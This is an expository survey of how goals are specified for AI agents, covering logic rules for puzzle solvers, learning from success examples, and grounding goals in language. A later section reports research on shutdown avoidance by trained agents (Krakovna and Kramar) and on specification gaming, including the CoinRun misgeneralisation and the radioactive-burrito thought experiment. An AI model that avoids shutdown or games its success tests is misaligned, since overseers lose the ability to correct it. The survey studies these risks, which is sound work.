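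1. Scramble a solved cube with between 100 and 200 random turns to get a start state $s_0$.
2. Make between 0 and 30 further random turns to reach a state $s_t$.
3. List the facts $F(s_t)$ and delete some of them at random. The facts that remain are the goal $A$. Because $s_t$ still matches them, at least one state in the goal set is certain to be reachable from $s_0$.
4. Adjust the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared error

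$$L(\theta) = \left(\min_{a}\left[c(s,a) + h_{\theta^-}(s_a,A)\right] - h_\theta(s,A)\right)^2 .$$

Here $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the weights, which the program replaces only occasionally so that the target does not change at every update. If $s$ already matches $A$, the target is 0. Otherwise, if the network estimates 6.0 for the current state and the lowest estimate among the 12 states one turn away is 4.1, the target is 5.1 and the squared error is 0.81. The formula does not use the number of turns from step 2, because twenty random turns may well end in a state that a shorter route could have reached, and deleting facts brings the goal closer still.

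Randomly deleting facts serves the same purpose as generating random queries about numbers in Goal-Set Hindsight Relabeling. The network's input marks each of the cube's 54 positions as one of six colours or as "unspecified". Agostinelli and colleagues trained the network on two million batches of 10,000 examples, or 20 billion pairs of a state and a goal, without specifying which patterns would be tested.

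### Reaching partial goals

They first tested the network on goals that were sets of facts without rules. For each of three puzzles, they generated 500 pairs of a start state and a goal. Each goal was a random subset of the facts true at the end of a long random walk, and could include all of them or none. They also used each puzzle's standard goal. Each program had 200 seconds per problem. The table gives the share of problems each program solved. For Fast Downward, it shows the best result from three distance estimates. In the sliding puzzles, the player moves numbered tiles around a square frame with one empty space. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid and can't pull them.

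| Puzzle | Goal | DeepCubeAg | Fast Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's cube | Solved cube | 100% | 0% |
| Rubik's cube | Random facts | 99.4% | 33.8% |
| 15 sliding tiles | Standard order | 100% | 80.8% |
| 15 sliding tiles | Random facts | 100% | 89.2% |
| 24 sliding tiles | Standard order | 100% | 1.0% |
| 24 sliding tiles | Random facts | 99.6% | 26.0% |
| Sokoban | Standard test levels | 100% | 100% |

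Fast Downward solved mostly easy goals. Its solutions to the random cube goals averaged about 8 turns, while DeepCubeAg solved nearly all of these goals, with solutions averaging 15 turns. The comparison is somewhat unequal. Fast Downward needs no training, and the 200 seconds exclude DeepCubeAg's training time. DeepCubeAg also ran its network on two graphics processors. But Fast Downward needs a formal description of every action, whereas DeepCubeAg needs only a program that carries actions out.

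Accepting any goal made solutions slightly worse on two of the three puzzles. When the goal was the solved cube, DeepCubeAg found a shortest solution 35% of the time, compared with 60% for the original DeepCubeA, although its solutions were only half a turn longer on average. On the 24-tile puzzle, the rates were 55% and 97%. On the 15-tile puzzle, DeepCubeAg did at least as well as DeepCubeA.

### From rules to facts

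A set of facts is only a partial assignment, so it can't express "cup on the table", which allows four positions. Agostinelli and colleagues therefore added a layer above the network, where the user writes rules and a separate program, the solver, finds sets of facts that satisfy them.

The rules are in answer set programming. As *Generalizing Learned Knowledge in Answer Set Solving* explains, the user of such a language describes the logic of a problem and leaves it to the solver to find a solution. A rule has a head, the symbol `:-`, which means "if", and a body. The head is true if everything in the body is true. For the cup, one could write:

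```
on_table :- cup_at(P), P <= 4.
```

The capital $P$ is a variable that stands for any place, so this line covers all four positions on the table. Commas mean "and". The solver looks for *stable models*, which are sets of facts that the rules both allow and justify. A short example shows what this means:

```
on_table :- not on_floor.
on_floor :- not on_table.
```

To check whether a set of facts is stable, the solver deletes every rule that has a "not" condition the set contradicts, removes the "not" conditions from the remaining rules, and derives everything it can. The set is stable if the result is the set itself. For the set containing only `on_table`, the second rule is deleted, the first now simply states that `on_table` is true, and the result is the original set. The set containing only `on_floor` passes in the same way. The set with both facts fails because both rules are deleted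 and neither fact can be derived. The empty set fails because both rules remain and produce two facts. The program therefore has two stable models, one for each place the cup could be.

For the Rubik's cube, Agostinelli and colleagues first wrote background rules that define colours, faces and pieces, and what it means for a piece to show a colour on a face. With this vocabulary, a cross takes one rule. A simplified version for a white cross on the white face is:

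```
white_cross :-
   #count{E : edge(E), shows(E, white, white_face)} = 4.
```

The cross exists if the number of edge pieces `E` that show white on the white face is four. The original rule also has variables for the face and the colour, so it covers every possible cross. The user adds a rule with the head `goal`, for example `goal :- white_cross.` The line `:- not goal.` has no head, so it excludes every model in which `goal` is not true. A *choice rule* lets the solver include any of the 324 possible facts about stickers, one for each combination of 54 positions and six colours.

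The solver may return a model with facts that the goal does not need, such as the colour of a corner on the opposite face. The program removes facts one at a time, as long as `goal` can still be true without them. For the white cross, the four white edge stickers remain. The network receives this smallest set of facts, called a *candidate*, as its goal. The rules are never part of the network's input, so the user can write new ones, or switch to another logic language, without retraining it.

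For some problems, the solver alone would be enough. A head teacher who describes a timetable completely in rules needs no agent, because a model that satisfies the rules is already a timetable. A cross on the cube is easy to describe and draw, but the program needs the network and the search to reach it from a scrambled cube by legal turns.

### Sampling, searching and refining

A program may have many candidates, and some may be useless. The full procedure is therefore a loop:

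1. The solver samples a candidate $A$.
2. A\* search, guided by $h(s,A)$, looks for a path from the current state to any state that matches $A$.
3. If the search finds no path within its budget, the program bans $A$ and every larger set that contains it, and the solver samples another candidate.
4. If the search finds a path, the program checks the final state against the complete set of rules. If the state passes, the problem is solved.
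5. If the state fails, the program refines the candidate. It asks the solver for a model that contains all the facts in $A$ and at least one more, and searches again. If there is no such model, it samples a new candidate.

When the rules use negation, a state can match the candidate and still fail in step 4, even though the candidate came from the rules. In answer set programming, "not" means *negation as failure*. According to *Conflict Generalisation in ASP*, it refers to an absence of information, so the solver treats a statement as false as long as nothing proves it true.

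In slides about their method, Agostinelli and colleagues give the example of a white cross with no yellow stickers on the white face. The candidate is the same four white edge stickers as before. It contains no fact about the corners, so nothing proves that any of them is yellow, and "no yellow" counts as true. But every corner of a real cube has a colour, so the search can end in a state with a white cross and one yellow corner, which matches all four facts and breaks the rule. This would happen often, since 53% of all states of a standard cube with a white cross have some yellow on the white face, by a count of the possible corner arrangements.

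The candidate doesn't mention the corner variables, although the user's rules restrict them. Refinement can add this restriction step by step. The solver might add "this corner is red" to the four white edges, so the next search has to satisfy five facts. If the new final state has yellow at another corner, the program refines again. Once the candidate gives all four corners a colour other than yellow, no matching state can break the rule.

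Rules without negation do not have this problem. They are *monotonic*, meaning that additional facts never undo a conclusion. With negation, learning that a corner is yellow can overturn the conclusion that the goal is met, so the rules are *non-monotonic*. Son, Pontelli and Baral (2012), in *A Non-Monotonic Goal Specification Language for Planning with Preferences*, had already built a language for non-monotonic planning goals that can also give some goals priority over others.

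Negation has caused trouble in classical planners too. In *Uncaught negation in goal*, Fast Downward user pgj (2021) reported that the planner mishandled a goal that required the same fact to be both true and false. No plan can achieve that, but Fast Downward returned a plan of zero steps as a solution. Its developers have since resolved the bug. Negation can also slow planning. In *Lazy Evaluation of Negative Preconditions in Planning Domains*, Franco, Roberts and Bernardini (2024) found that Fast Downward's way of representing facts scales poorly when actions have negated conditions.

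### Reaching goals written as rules

Agostinelli and colleagues tested the complete procedure on eight goals, with 100 start states for each. The cube patterns came from a hobbyists' collection. In a "spot", all eight stickers around a face's centre share a colour that differs from the centre's. A "cup" is the same except that one edge sticker matches the centre.

| Goal | Solved | Average path cost | Candidates tried | Search time (seconds) |
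|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube: solved | 100% | 24.4 | 1 | 4 |
| Cube: matching crosses on all six faces | 100% | 13.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cube: cups on four faces | 100% | 24.3 | 42.5 | 374 |
| Cube: a cup facing a spot | 100% | 18.0 | 27.7 | 241 |
| Cube: checkerboards on two opposite faces | 100% | 23.9 | 1 | 4 |
| Sokoban: no box can move | 100% | 35.2 | 6.4 | 16 |
| Sokoban: boxes form a larger box | 88% | 33.8 | 1.9 | 6 |
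| Sokoban: boxes at the player's four corners | 77% | 34.4 | 1.3 | 4 |

The second row is the best evidence that the network learned distances to sets. The goal is a cross on each face in the colour of that face's centre. Every reachable cube with all its edges in place meets this condition, whatever its corners look like. There are 44,089,920 such cubes, including the solved one. An agent that always headed for the solved cube would need about 24 turns. DeepCubeAg needed 13, so it was finding much closer members of the set without being told which ones they were. The searches for both goals had the same settings, although neither guarantees a shortest path.

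The two rows with cups show the problem with running the solver and the network separately. The solver is given the colours of the pieces but not which arrangements can be reached by turning the faces. Only one in twelve ways of reassembling a dismantled cube gives a solvable cube, and flipping a single edge piece makes a solvable cube unsolvable. Agostinelli and colleagues had added some constraints, such as that two stickers of one piece can't be on opposite faces, but these don't exclude every impossible cube. They think that many of the candidates for the cup patterns represented only unreachable states. The program used its whole search budget on each such candidate before banning it, and a typical problem took more than four minutes to search instead of a few seconds.

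In Sokoban, whether a goal can be reached also depends on the start state. Walls never move, so the program had to copy their positions from the start state into each goal. All the failures happened because the program had banned every candidate. Agostinelli and colleagues show two start states with too little open floor to arrange the boxes as required, and suggest that the goal may have been unreachable in the failed cases. However, the program bans a candidate when 50 rounds of search fail to find a path, which doesn't prove that no path exists. A longer search might therefore have succeeded in some of the 12% and 23% of cases that failed.

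They propose training the network on unreachable goals as well, so that it learns to give them very high distances and the program can skip them. In the published experiments, every training goal was reachable by construction, so the network had no unreachable goals to learn from.

### Using the facts that break a rule

When a final state breaks a rule, the 2024 procedure looks for any larger candidate that satisfies the rules. The added facts may be unrelated to the violation. For example, if the violation is a yellow top left corner, adding a colour for the bottom right corner does not help.

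*A Conflict-Driven Approach for Reaching Goals Specified with Negation as Failure* (Agostinelli, 2025) introduced a method that uses conflicts found during the search to decide how to refine the goal. In the example, the conflict is the yellow sticker, and a useful refinement gives that corner another colour. The term "conflict-driven" comes from work on solvers. *Conflict-Driven Answer Set Solving* (Gebser et al., 2007) applied techniques from constraint solving, where programs learn from the contradictions they run into, to answer set solving. Those solvers find conflicts while searching among possible models, whereas Agostinelli's method uses conflicts between the rules and states that the agent's search has reached.

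The method starts from the empty set of facts, which every state matches. If the current state breaks a rule, the program creates several refinements and prioritizes the closer ones. This is a form of branch and bound, a standard way to explore alternatives while discarding those that can't improve on the best solution found so far. The program examines only a limited number of refinements at each step, so it can miss a nearby solution or fail to find any solution.

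This gradual approach works only if the user states the goal as something that must be absent. Otherwise the program can still start from the empty set, but its first refinement must include everything the rule requires, after which it can't refine the candidate further. Suppose the user wants a cube on which no sticker around the white centre is white. The user could require each of the eight stickers to have a colour other than white. Every candidate must then specify all eight colours, and the solver picks among up to $5^8 = 390{,}625$ combinations without knowing the cube's current state. The user could instead require that none of the eight stickers has the same colour as the centre. The empty set already satisfies that rule, and the program adds facts only where the cube breaks it.

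The slides by Agostinelli and colleagues contain two sets of results for this goal from a 2024 workshop version of the method. The sets differ considerably, so the table gives the range across both.

| Form of the rule and kind of refinement | Solved | Average path cost | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sticker has another colour | 49–70% | 6.3–11.5 | 133–565 |
| No sticker matches, random refinement | 46–99% | 1.7–4.4 | 36–95 |
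| No sticker matches, conflict-driven refinement | 100% | 1.3–1.8 | 2–6 |

The path costs include only solved problems, so they do not all refer to the same start states. Still, conflict-driven refinement was faster and solved at least as many problems in both sets. Another goal, on the 24-tile puzzle, was for every row to have an even sum. Solutions averaged 84 to 87 moves when the rule required each row to be even. When the rule forbade any odd row, conflict-driven refinement needed only 13 to 22. The abstract of Agostinelli's 2025 paper also reports that using conflicts shortened paths significantly and can make the search much faster. For goals written with negation, it reports only that the path search can be much more efficient.

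Both ways of writing each rule define the same goal set, but the agent took much longer routes and ended in different states when the rule was positive. A user who checks only that a rule accepts the right states will not notice this difference.

### Beyond puzzles

*The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (Agostinelli, 2026) describes a free Python package that combines these methods. The user supplies functions that generate practice problems, choose a valid action, carry out an action and test whether a state meets a goal. The goal test can be any Python code, so a goal can be a set of states even if the user knows none of them, and it doesn't have to be written in logic. Users who want rules can represent goals as sets of facts and use an answer set solver, with or without conflict-driven refinement. The package can also translate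 problems into the standard language of classical planners, so users can run Fast Downward on them.

However, a goal test is not enough to train the network, which also needs a numerical code for the goal as input and many pairs of states and goals to practise on. DeepXube can create these pairs from random walks, as in the 2024 experiments, or by hindsight relabelling. In hindsight relabelling, if a practice search fails, the program picks one of the deepest states in the search and makes a goal from it. This always requires the map $m$ from states to goals. For a lock with a forgotten combination, the test is trivial to write, but "open" contains no information about how far the dials are from the right setting, so a network can't learn to estimate that distance from it.

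The 2024 paper suggested that chemists could list the properties a molecule should or should not have, and a search could then find both a suitable molecule and a way to make it. This still seems to be only a proposal. Agostinelli's 2026 paper on DeepXube mentions it again as an example of a possible goal but contains no experiments. It cites a 2024 workshop paper by Panta and colleagues that used learned distances and search to find chemical reaction pathways, a related but different task.

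Work on quantum circuits has come closer to this case. A quantum algorithm can be written as a matrix, and many circuits implement the same matrix, so the matrix defines a set of acceptable circuits without identifying any of them. Agostinelli cites a 2025 workshop paper by Turner, Agostinelli and Fu on building circuits for goals of this kind. These goals consist of a matrix and a test for it rather than a program of logical rules. The published tests of goals written as rules use the Rubik's cube, sliding tiles and Sokoban.

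### What the user still has to supply

These puzzles suit the method unusually well because their states are short lists of exact facts, each action has only one possible outcome, and a program can simulate millions of moves with little compute. Agostinelli acknowledges that writing a simulator by hand can be impractical for real problems such as robotic manipulation, and proposes learning one from data. Random walks are also a poor source of practice goals in environments with many dead ends, because most get stuck before reaching anything interesting.

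Rules also leave a gap between the set the user describes and the set the agent aims at. If the candidates of a monotonic program are $A_1, \ldots, A_n$, the goal set is the union of their goal sets, and the distance to it is

$$d(s,X) = \min_{i}\, d(s, X_{A_i}).$$

The network estimates the distance to one candidate at a time, and the solver chooses candidates without regard to distance. For "cup on the table", the solver has four candidates, one for each place on the table. With the cup and gripper at place 9, place 4 is five moves away and place 1 is eight. If the solver proposes place 1, the search will find a path, the final state will pass the test, and the program will stop. The program could easily compare all four candidates, but with hundreds of thousands it would face the same problem as an agent that has to evaluate every member of a goal set, although each candidate stands for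 many states.

Someone also has to define the vocabulary that the rules use. Agostinelli and colleagues could define a cross in one rule because they had already defined faces, colours and edge pieces, and because a program can read the colour of every sticker from the state. The user can add new words to the rules at any time, as long as the solver can reduce them to basic facts the network was trained to handle. A new kind of basic fact, such as how worn a sticker is, would require a new network. Many goals have no such vocabulary. Most people can recognise a tidy room or a neatly folded shirt in a photograph, but to state either one as a rule, someone would first have to decide which facts are relevant and write a program that extracts them from the pixels.

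## Can examples of success replace a description of the goal?

Someone who can't define a tidy room can still take photos of tidy rooms. In *example-based control*, the user supplies examples of good outcomes, and the system infers which other outcomes would be good. The examples show the desired outcome but not how to reach it. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) point out in *Replacing Rewards with Examples* that a person can therefore use two arms to prepare examples for a one-armed robot, or find examples on the internet.

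Three methods from 2018 to 2021 show how examples of success can replace a description of the goal. One learns a test for success, another learns to predict success, and the third learns a probability distribution over good states. Their published results are comparisons with algorithms from those years.

### A learned success test as the reward

A *success classifier* is a network that takes a state and returns the probability that the state is a success. To train one, the designer assigns the label 1 to the user's examples and 0 to states from a randomly acting agent. A standard learning algorithm can then use the logarithm of the probability as its reward. This reward rises from about −4.6 at a probability of 0.01 to about −0.7 at 0.5 and 0 at 1, so it can guide an agent that has never succeeded.

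However, training pushes the agent towards any state that scores well, including states unlike anything in the classifier's data. If the negative examples come from a randomly moving arm, which rarely lifts a cup, they may not include a cup held over the table. The classifier may then accept that state as a success. This is a *false acceptance*, an outcome that the classifier accepts but the user would reject.

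Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, a method known as VICE, reduce this problem by retraining the classifier as the agent learns. They repeatedly run the current policy, train the classifier to tell the states it visits from the user's examples, and update the policy with the new reward. The classifier has the form

$$D(s,a) = \frac{p_\theta(s,a)}{p_\theta(s,a) + \pi(a\mid s)},$$

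where $p_\theta$ is a learned score that is high for states like the examples and $\pi$ is the agent's policy. The reward is

$$\log D - \log(1-D) = \log p_\theta(s,a) - \log \pi(a\mid s).$$

The first term on the right rewards states that resemble the examples, and the second rewards actions the policy seldom takes, which keeps it exploring. If the agent finds a state that the classifier wrongly accepts, it visits that state often. These visits add many copies of the state to the negative examples, so the classifier's score for it falls.

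The user can also choose whether success should happen at every step, at one given moment or at least once. For "at least once", the probability of success is

$$\beta(s,a) = p(s,a) + \left(1-p(s,a)\right)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\beta(s')\right],$$

where $p(s,a)$ is the probability of success now and $\beta(s')$ is the probability of success from the next state onwards. If these are 0.2 and 0.5, the total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

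Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks: steering a point through a maze, walking an ant robot to a spot 3 metres away, and pushing a cylinder with a robot arm. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five trials, using the "at least once" version. The fixed classifier learned only from the examples and a random policy's states. The last column shows results for an agent that received the true yes-or-no reward.

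| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pushing, with images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The fixed classifier failed at the ant and pushing tasks. VICE did better on both than even the true reward, although the ant results varied widely between trials. Fu and colleagues explain that the learned probability rises gradually as the agent approaches success, whereas the true reward stays at 0 until the agent succeeds.

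### Asking the user about suspicious successes

Few users would photograph even 10,000 good outcomes, and VICE with images usually needs around 50,000, according to *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019). Their robot started with far fewer examples and occasionally showed the user an image to ask whether it was a success.

The usual way to choose which states to ask the user about is to pick those where the classifier is least certain. Singh and colleagues found that this worked poorly, and got better results by asking about the state with the highest estimated probability of success among those seen since the last question. The agent seeks out states that score well, so wrongly accepting one of them does more damage than misjudging a state that scores badly. If the user answers no, the state becomes a negative example and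 the classifier is less likely to accept others like it.

Singh and colleagues combined a version of VICE that reuses old experience with questions asking a person whether the robot had succeeded. Each training run needed between 25 and 75 answers, although a run produces tens of thousands of states. Physical robots learned to put a book on a shelf, drape a cloth over an object and push a mug onto a coaster, with one to four hours of practice for each task. The method still depends on a person recognising success in the robot's camera image.

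### Predicting success directly

VICE first learns a reward and then learns to maximize it. Eysenbach and colleagues combined these steps in *recursive classification of examples*. Their network estimates whether success lies ahead, whatever the present state looks like. It is a classifier $C(s,a)$ that separates moves leading to success from ordinary moves, with the two classes weighted so that

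$$F(s,a) = \frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)}$$

equals the probability of success at a future moment. That moment is random, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later moments less likely. The correct values satisfy

$$F(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p(e=1\mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(s',a')\right],$$

where $e=1$ means that the task is solved and $(s',a')$ is the next state and action.

Nobody knows $p(e=1\mid s)$, the probability that a given state counts as success, so training uses the user's examples instead. The network learns to output 1 for these examples, with weight $1-\gamma$. For a recorded move, it computes $w$, its estimate of $F$ at the next state, and uses the target $\gamma w/(1+\gamma w)$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $w$ is 0.5, the target for $C$ is 0.45/1.45, or about 0.31, which makes $F$ equal to 0.45. Estimates of success therefore spread backwards from the examples, much as distances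 spread outwards from the solved cube in DeepCubeA.

With 200 examples per task, the method outperformed VICE and several imitation methods on seven simulated tasks, including hammering a nail and picking an object out of a bin. The other methods made no progress on those two. In a test with camera images, the agent had to reach a red object whose size changed in every attempt. The agent couldn't change the object's size, so it could never return to an example, but it still learned the task. Every method failed on harder image tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues also warn that the network's probabilities are poorly calibrated, so an output of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance.

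### What the examples leave out

Examples alone don't determine how good each state is. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(e=1\mid s) = \frac{p_U(s\mid e=1)\;p_U(e=1)}{p_U(s)},$$

where $p_U(s)$ is how often the user was in state $s$ while collecting examples, whether or not they succeeded. The examples show only $p_U(s\mid e=1)$, how often each state occurs among the successes.

The same set of success examples can come from different success rates. Suppose 90 of 100 examples show a cup at place 1 and the other 10 show it at place 4. If the user made 100 attempts at each place, place 1 works 90% of the time and place 4 works 10% of the time. If the user made 900 attempts at place 1 and 10 at place 4, place 1 works 10% of the time and place 4 always works.

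Eysenbach and colleagues' standard method assumes that the user visited states as often as they appear in the agent's data. This can go wrong if, as in their example, a person puts things away at eye level and a robot practises mostly on low shelves. The eye-level shelf is common in the examples but rare in the robot's data, so the method rates it as better, although it may be much harder for the robot to reach.

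They also analyse a cautious alternative, which assumes the least favourable $p_U(s)$. The best policy then aims for many of the examples, including difficult ones, so it still does well if some are mislabelled. The agent therefore misses some of the shorter routes that a goal set allows.

### Letting the spread of the examples choose the variables

Recursive classification learns one task at a time. Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, trained a single policy that takes a probability distribution over good states as its goal. In the simplest version this is a Gaussian, a bell curve in several dimensions, with an average $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that records how much each variable varies and which variables move together. The reward is

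$$r(s) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu).$$

A variable that hardly varies among the examples gets a large weight, and one that varies widely gets a small weight.

Suppose the user gives four examples of "cup on the table" in the cup world. No two variables are correlated here, so the weight of each variable is 1 divided by its variance.

| | Cup | Gripper | Vase (1 = whole) |
|---|---|---|---|
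| Example A | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Example B | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Example C | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Example D | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Average | 2.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Variance | 1.25 | 11.25 | 0 |
| Weight | 0.8 | 0.09 | infinite |

Nasiriany and colleagues set entries of $\Sigma^{-1}$ below 0.25 to zero, which removes the gripper from the goal, as the user would want. The vase's variance of 0 has to become a small positive number before the formula works. With 0.01, the reward for cup position $c$ and vase condition $v$ is

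$$r = -0.4\,(c-2.5)^2 - 50\,(v-1)^2.$$

The reward is −0.1 at places 2 and 3, −0.9 at places 1 and 4, −2.5 at place 5 and −22.5 at place 10. Breaking the vase subtracts another 50. If success means a reward of at least −0.9, the successful states are exactly the 40 with the cup on the table and the vase whole. The reward itself matches the user's wishes less closely than this test does, because it is higher in the middle of the table.

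A Gaussian can also capture relations. If the items in every example are inside a box but the box keeps moving, the covariance matrix shows that they move together, a relation that no partial assignment can express. For goals with several separate regions, Nasiriany and colleagues used a mixture of four Gaussians, and for images they fitted the distribution to a learned code instead of to pixels. During training, they used a state the agent had reached as the new mean and drew a covariance matrix at random from earlier goals. This extends hindsight relabelling from single states to distributions.

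Tests of the method used 30 to 50 examples per task. In three simulated tasks, the agent had to put one object in a box and ignore three others, move an object to any of four places, or move a robot's hand to a position using only images. It often did as well as an agent with the true reward. VICE often failed, perhaps because it needed more examples. The method also beat hindsight relabelling on longer tasks, such as putting four blocks in a box, but it had examples of each intermediate step, which hindsight relabelling couldn't use.

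### Is the whole vase a requirement or a coincidence?

In the cup example, the vase received the largest weight, although the user never mentioned it. This helps if the user minds broken vases. But if a lamp were lit in all four examples because the user prepared them in the evening, its column in the table would be identical to the vase's, and the agent would consider an unlit lamp as bad as a broken vase.

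The four examples can't distinguish the two cases, and how much they reveal depends again on $p_U(s)$. If vases in the user's home are whole 99% of the time, four examples chosen without regard to the vase will all show it whole with probability 0.99⁴, or about 96%, so they are almost no evidence that the user cares about it. If vases were whole only half the time, that probability would be 1 in 16, and four examples with a whole vase would be a strong hint that the user cares. Examples are therefore least informative about things that rarely go wrong, which include many side effects.

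VICE has the same difficulty. If the agent sometimes breaks the vase or leaves the lamp unlit during training, those states become negative examples. Every positive example has a whole vase and a lit lamp, so the classifier can learn to require both. If the agent does neither, no negative example teaches the classifier to require a whole vase or a lit lamp.

An example of success with the lamp off would show that the lamp doesn't have to be on, and a broken vase labelled as a failure would show that the vase must stay intact, but the user has to think of these examples. General knowledge of what people care about would also help, and a language model asked to judge the outcome may supply some. With the queries that Vélez García and colleagues introduced in 2026, the user marks which variables count, so the agent doesn't have to infer them.

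### Several goals that fit the same training

Four examples of success reduce the cup world's $2^{200}$ possible goal sets to the $2^{196}$ that contain all four. Each further label, positive or negative, halves that number. In any realistic world, labels can't narrow the possibilities to one, so what a learning system learns depends heavily on which patterns its network and training algorithm pick up most easily.

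In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It still avoided obstacles competently but behaved as if its goal were to go right. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

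The reward in this experiment was correct, so a perfect success test would not have prevented the failure. When the test itself is learned from examples, the same ambiguity can cause both the classifier and the policy to learn the wrong pattern.

Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, however, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on its location. Varying the training levels also requires the designer to know what to vary.

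*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent called ACE learned the correct goal after further training in levels where the coin was not at the end, without reward information from those levels. The algorithm can learn from such levels that reaching the coin and reaching the end are different goals, but not which one the designer meant. It must get that information from another source, such as a built-in assumption.

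Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, give a name to the goals that training can't tell apart. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the trained agent's behaviour in training was optimal:

$$G_T = \{\theta : a_s \text{ maximizes } Q_\theta(s,a) \text{ for every } s \in S_{\text{train}}\}.$$

Here $\theta$ assigns a reward to each state, $S_{\text{train}}$ contains the states visited in training, $a_s$ is the action the trained agent takes in $s$, and $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect under $\theta$ from taking $a$ in $s$. Despite its name, the set contains possible goals rather than acceptable states. In CoinRun, it includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

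Krakovna and Kramar use the definition to study an agent that can either shut down or carry on in an unfamiliar situation. Training doesn't determine the rewards there, so one can swap the reward for shutting down with the reward for a state the agent can visit repeatedly. If the agent gives enough weight to the future, this swap turns a goal that leads it to shut down into one that leads it to avoid shutdown. They conclude that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown, assuming that its goal is drawn uniformly at random from those compatible with training and that it can't return from the new situation to familiar states.

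The uniform choice is the weakest of these assumptions. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Colour and shape fitted the training equally well, but the agent chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. Training produces some of the goals that fit the examples more often than others, and designers can't yet reliably predict which.

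### Accepting only what resembles the examples

One response to this ambiguity is to accept fewer outcomes. *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, proposes learning a simple rule that also accepts as few cases as possible. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of an unknown concept and 4, 14 and 28 are not. "Odd numbers" fits, but it accepts infinitely many numbers. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" accepts nine, and "primes from 3 to 19" accepts seven. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" accepts the fewest, but it lists the examples and so could never accept a new case.

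The article's main example is a machine that has to make a safe burrito after seeing five good burritos and five other things. If none of the other things is a poisoned burrito, the simplest rule that separates the two groups need not exclude poison. If the user adds a burrito poisoned with botulinum to the second group, the new rule might still allow ricin, and the user can't think of every poison. A conservative rule would accept only things similar to the five good burritos, which contain no poison, so the user wouldn't have to list the dangers.

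The same rule would keep the vase whole, but it would also require the lamp to be lit. The drawback of conservatism is *false rejection*, which means refusing outcomes that the user would accept. Suppose the examples show the cup only at places 2 and 3, the gripper only at places 7 to 10 and the vase whole. A rule that stays within those ranges accepts 2 × 4 = 8 of the 40 acceptable states. If something is blocking places 2 and 3, the agent has to give up, even though the user would accept places 1 and 4.

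A comment on the article suggests training a classifier with a penalty 100 times as large for false acceptances as for false rejections. The classifier should then accept an outcome only if the probability that it is good exceeds 100/101, or about 99%. Another comment objects that the examples may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed. The classifier could then give a bad outcome a 99% probability of being good, so it is safer to stay very close to the known examples.

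But closeness has to be measured in some set of features. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* gives the example of asking for a strawberry and getting a plastic one, which might look the same to a camera. So the conservative rule has to apply to the object itself, or to the machine's model of it, and not only to its image. *Learning a concept using only positive examples* proposes comparing a system's behaviour with a "natural" distribution. In response, Stuart_Armstrong (2017), in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, imagined a system that makes burritos score as less unnatural by putting tiny machines in them to filter out some of the ordinary carbon. A commenter replied that a burrito full of machines would itself be unnatural. Armstrong agreed, but pointed out that the test allowed burritos both with and without metal.

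These are thought experiments and do not test the proposal. Arbital warns that a powerful search might still find a dangerous case inside a conservative boundary. It also suggests that the machine could show unusual plans to the user before acting, which would allow some good outcomes that a strict rule would reject. As with the questions in Singh and colleagues' experiments, this helps only if the user can see what is wrong, and a user may not be able to see that a burrito is poisoned with botulinum.

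## Can ordinary language or a list of criteria state the goal?

Most people would give a robot arm its goal in a sentence, such as "put the cup on the table". The user doesn't need photographs of success or logical rules, and the sentence describes a set of states, 80 of them in the cup world. But the sentence can't be used to test for success until something connects its words to states. Some researchers have generated states that match the sentence and had the agent pursue one. Others have given the sentence directly to the policy, or asked a model that handles both text and images whether the outcome fits.

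### Turning a sentence into configurations

*Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* (Akakzia, Colas and colleagues, 2020) presents DECSTR, a simulated robot arm that handles three coloured blocks. DECSTR describes the blocks by nine yes-or-no facts: whether each of the three pairs is close together, and whether each block is above each of the others. Of the $2^9 = 512$ combinations, 35 are physically possible. The agent practised without language, using hindsight relabelling, until it could reach all 35.

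Afterwards, a simulated partner described what had changed in 5,000 attempts, using 102 simple sentences such as "get red above green". Another network learned from these descriptions to generate final configurations that fit a given sentence and starting position. On average, 16.7 configurations fit, though the training data included only 3.4 of them. Even for sentences it had never seen, the network found at least 90% of the fitting configurations with 100 samples per sentence, and at least 93% of its samples were correct.

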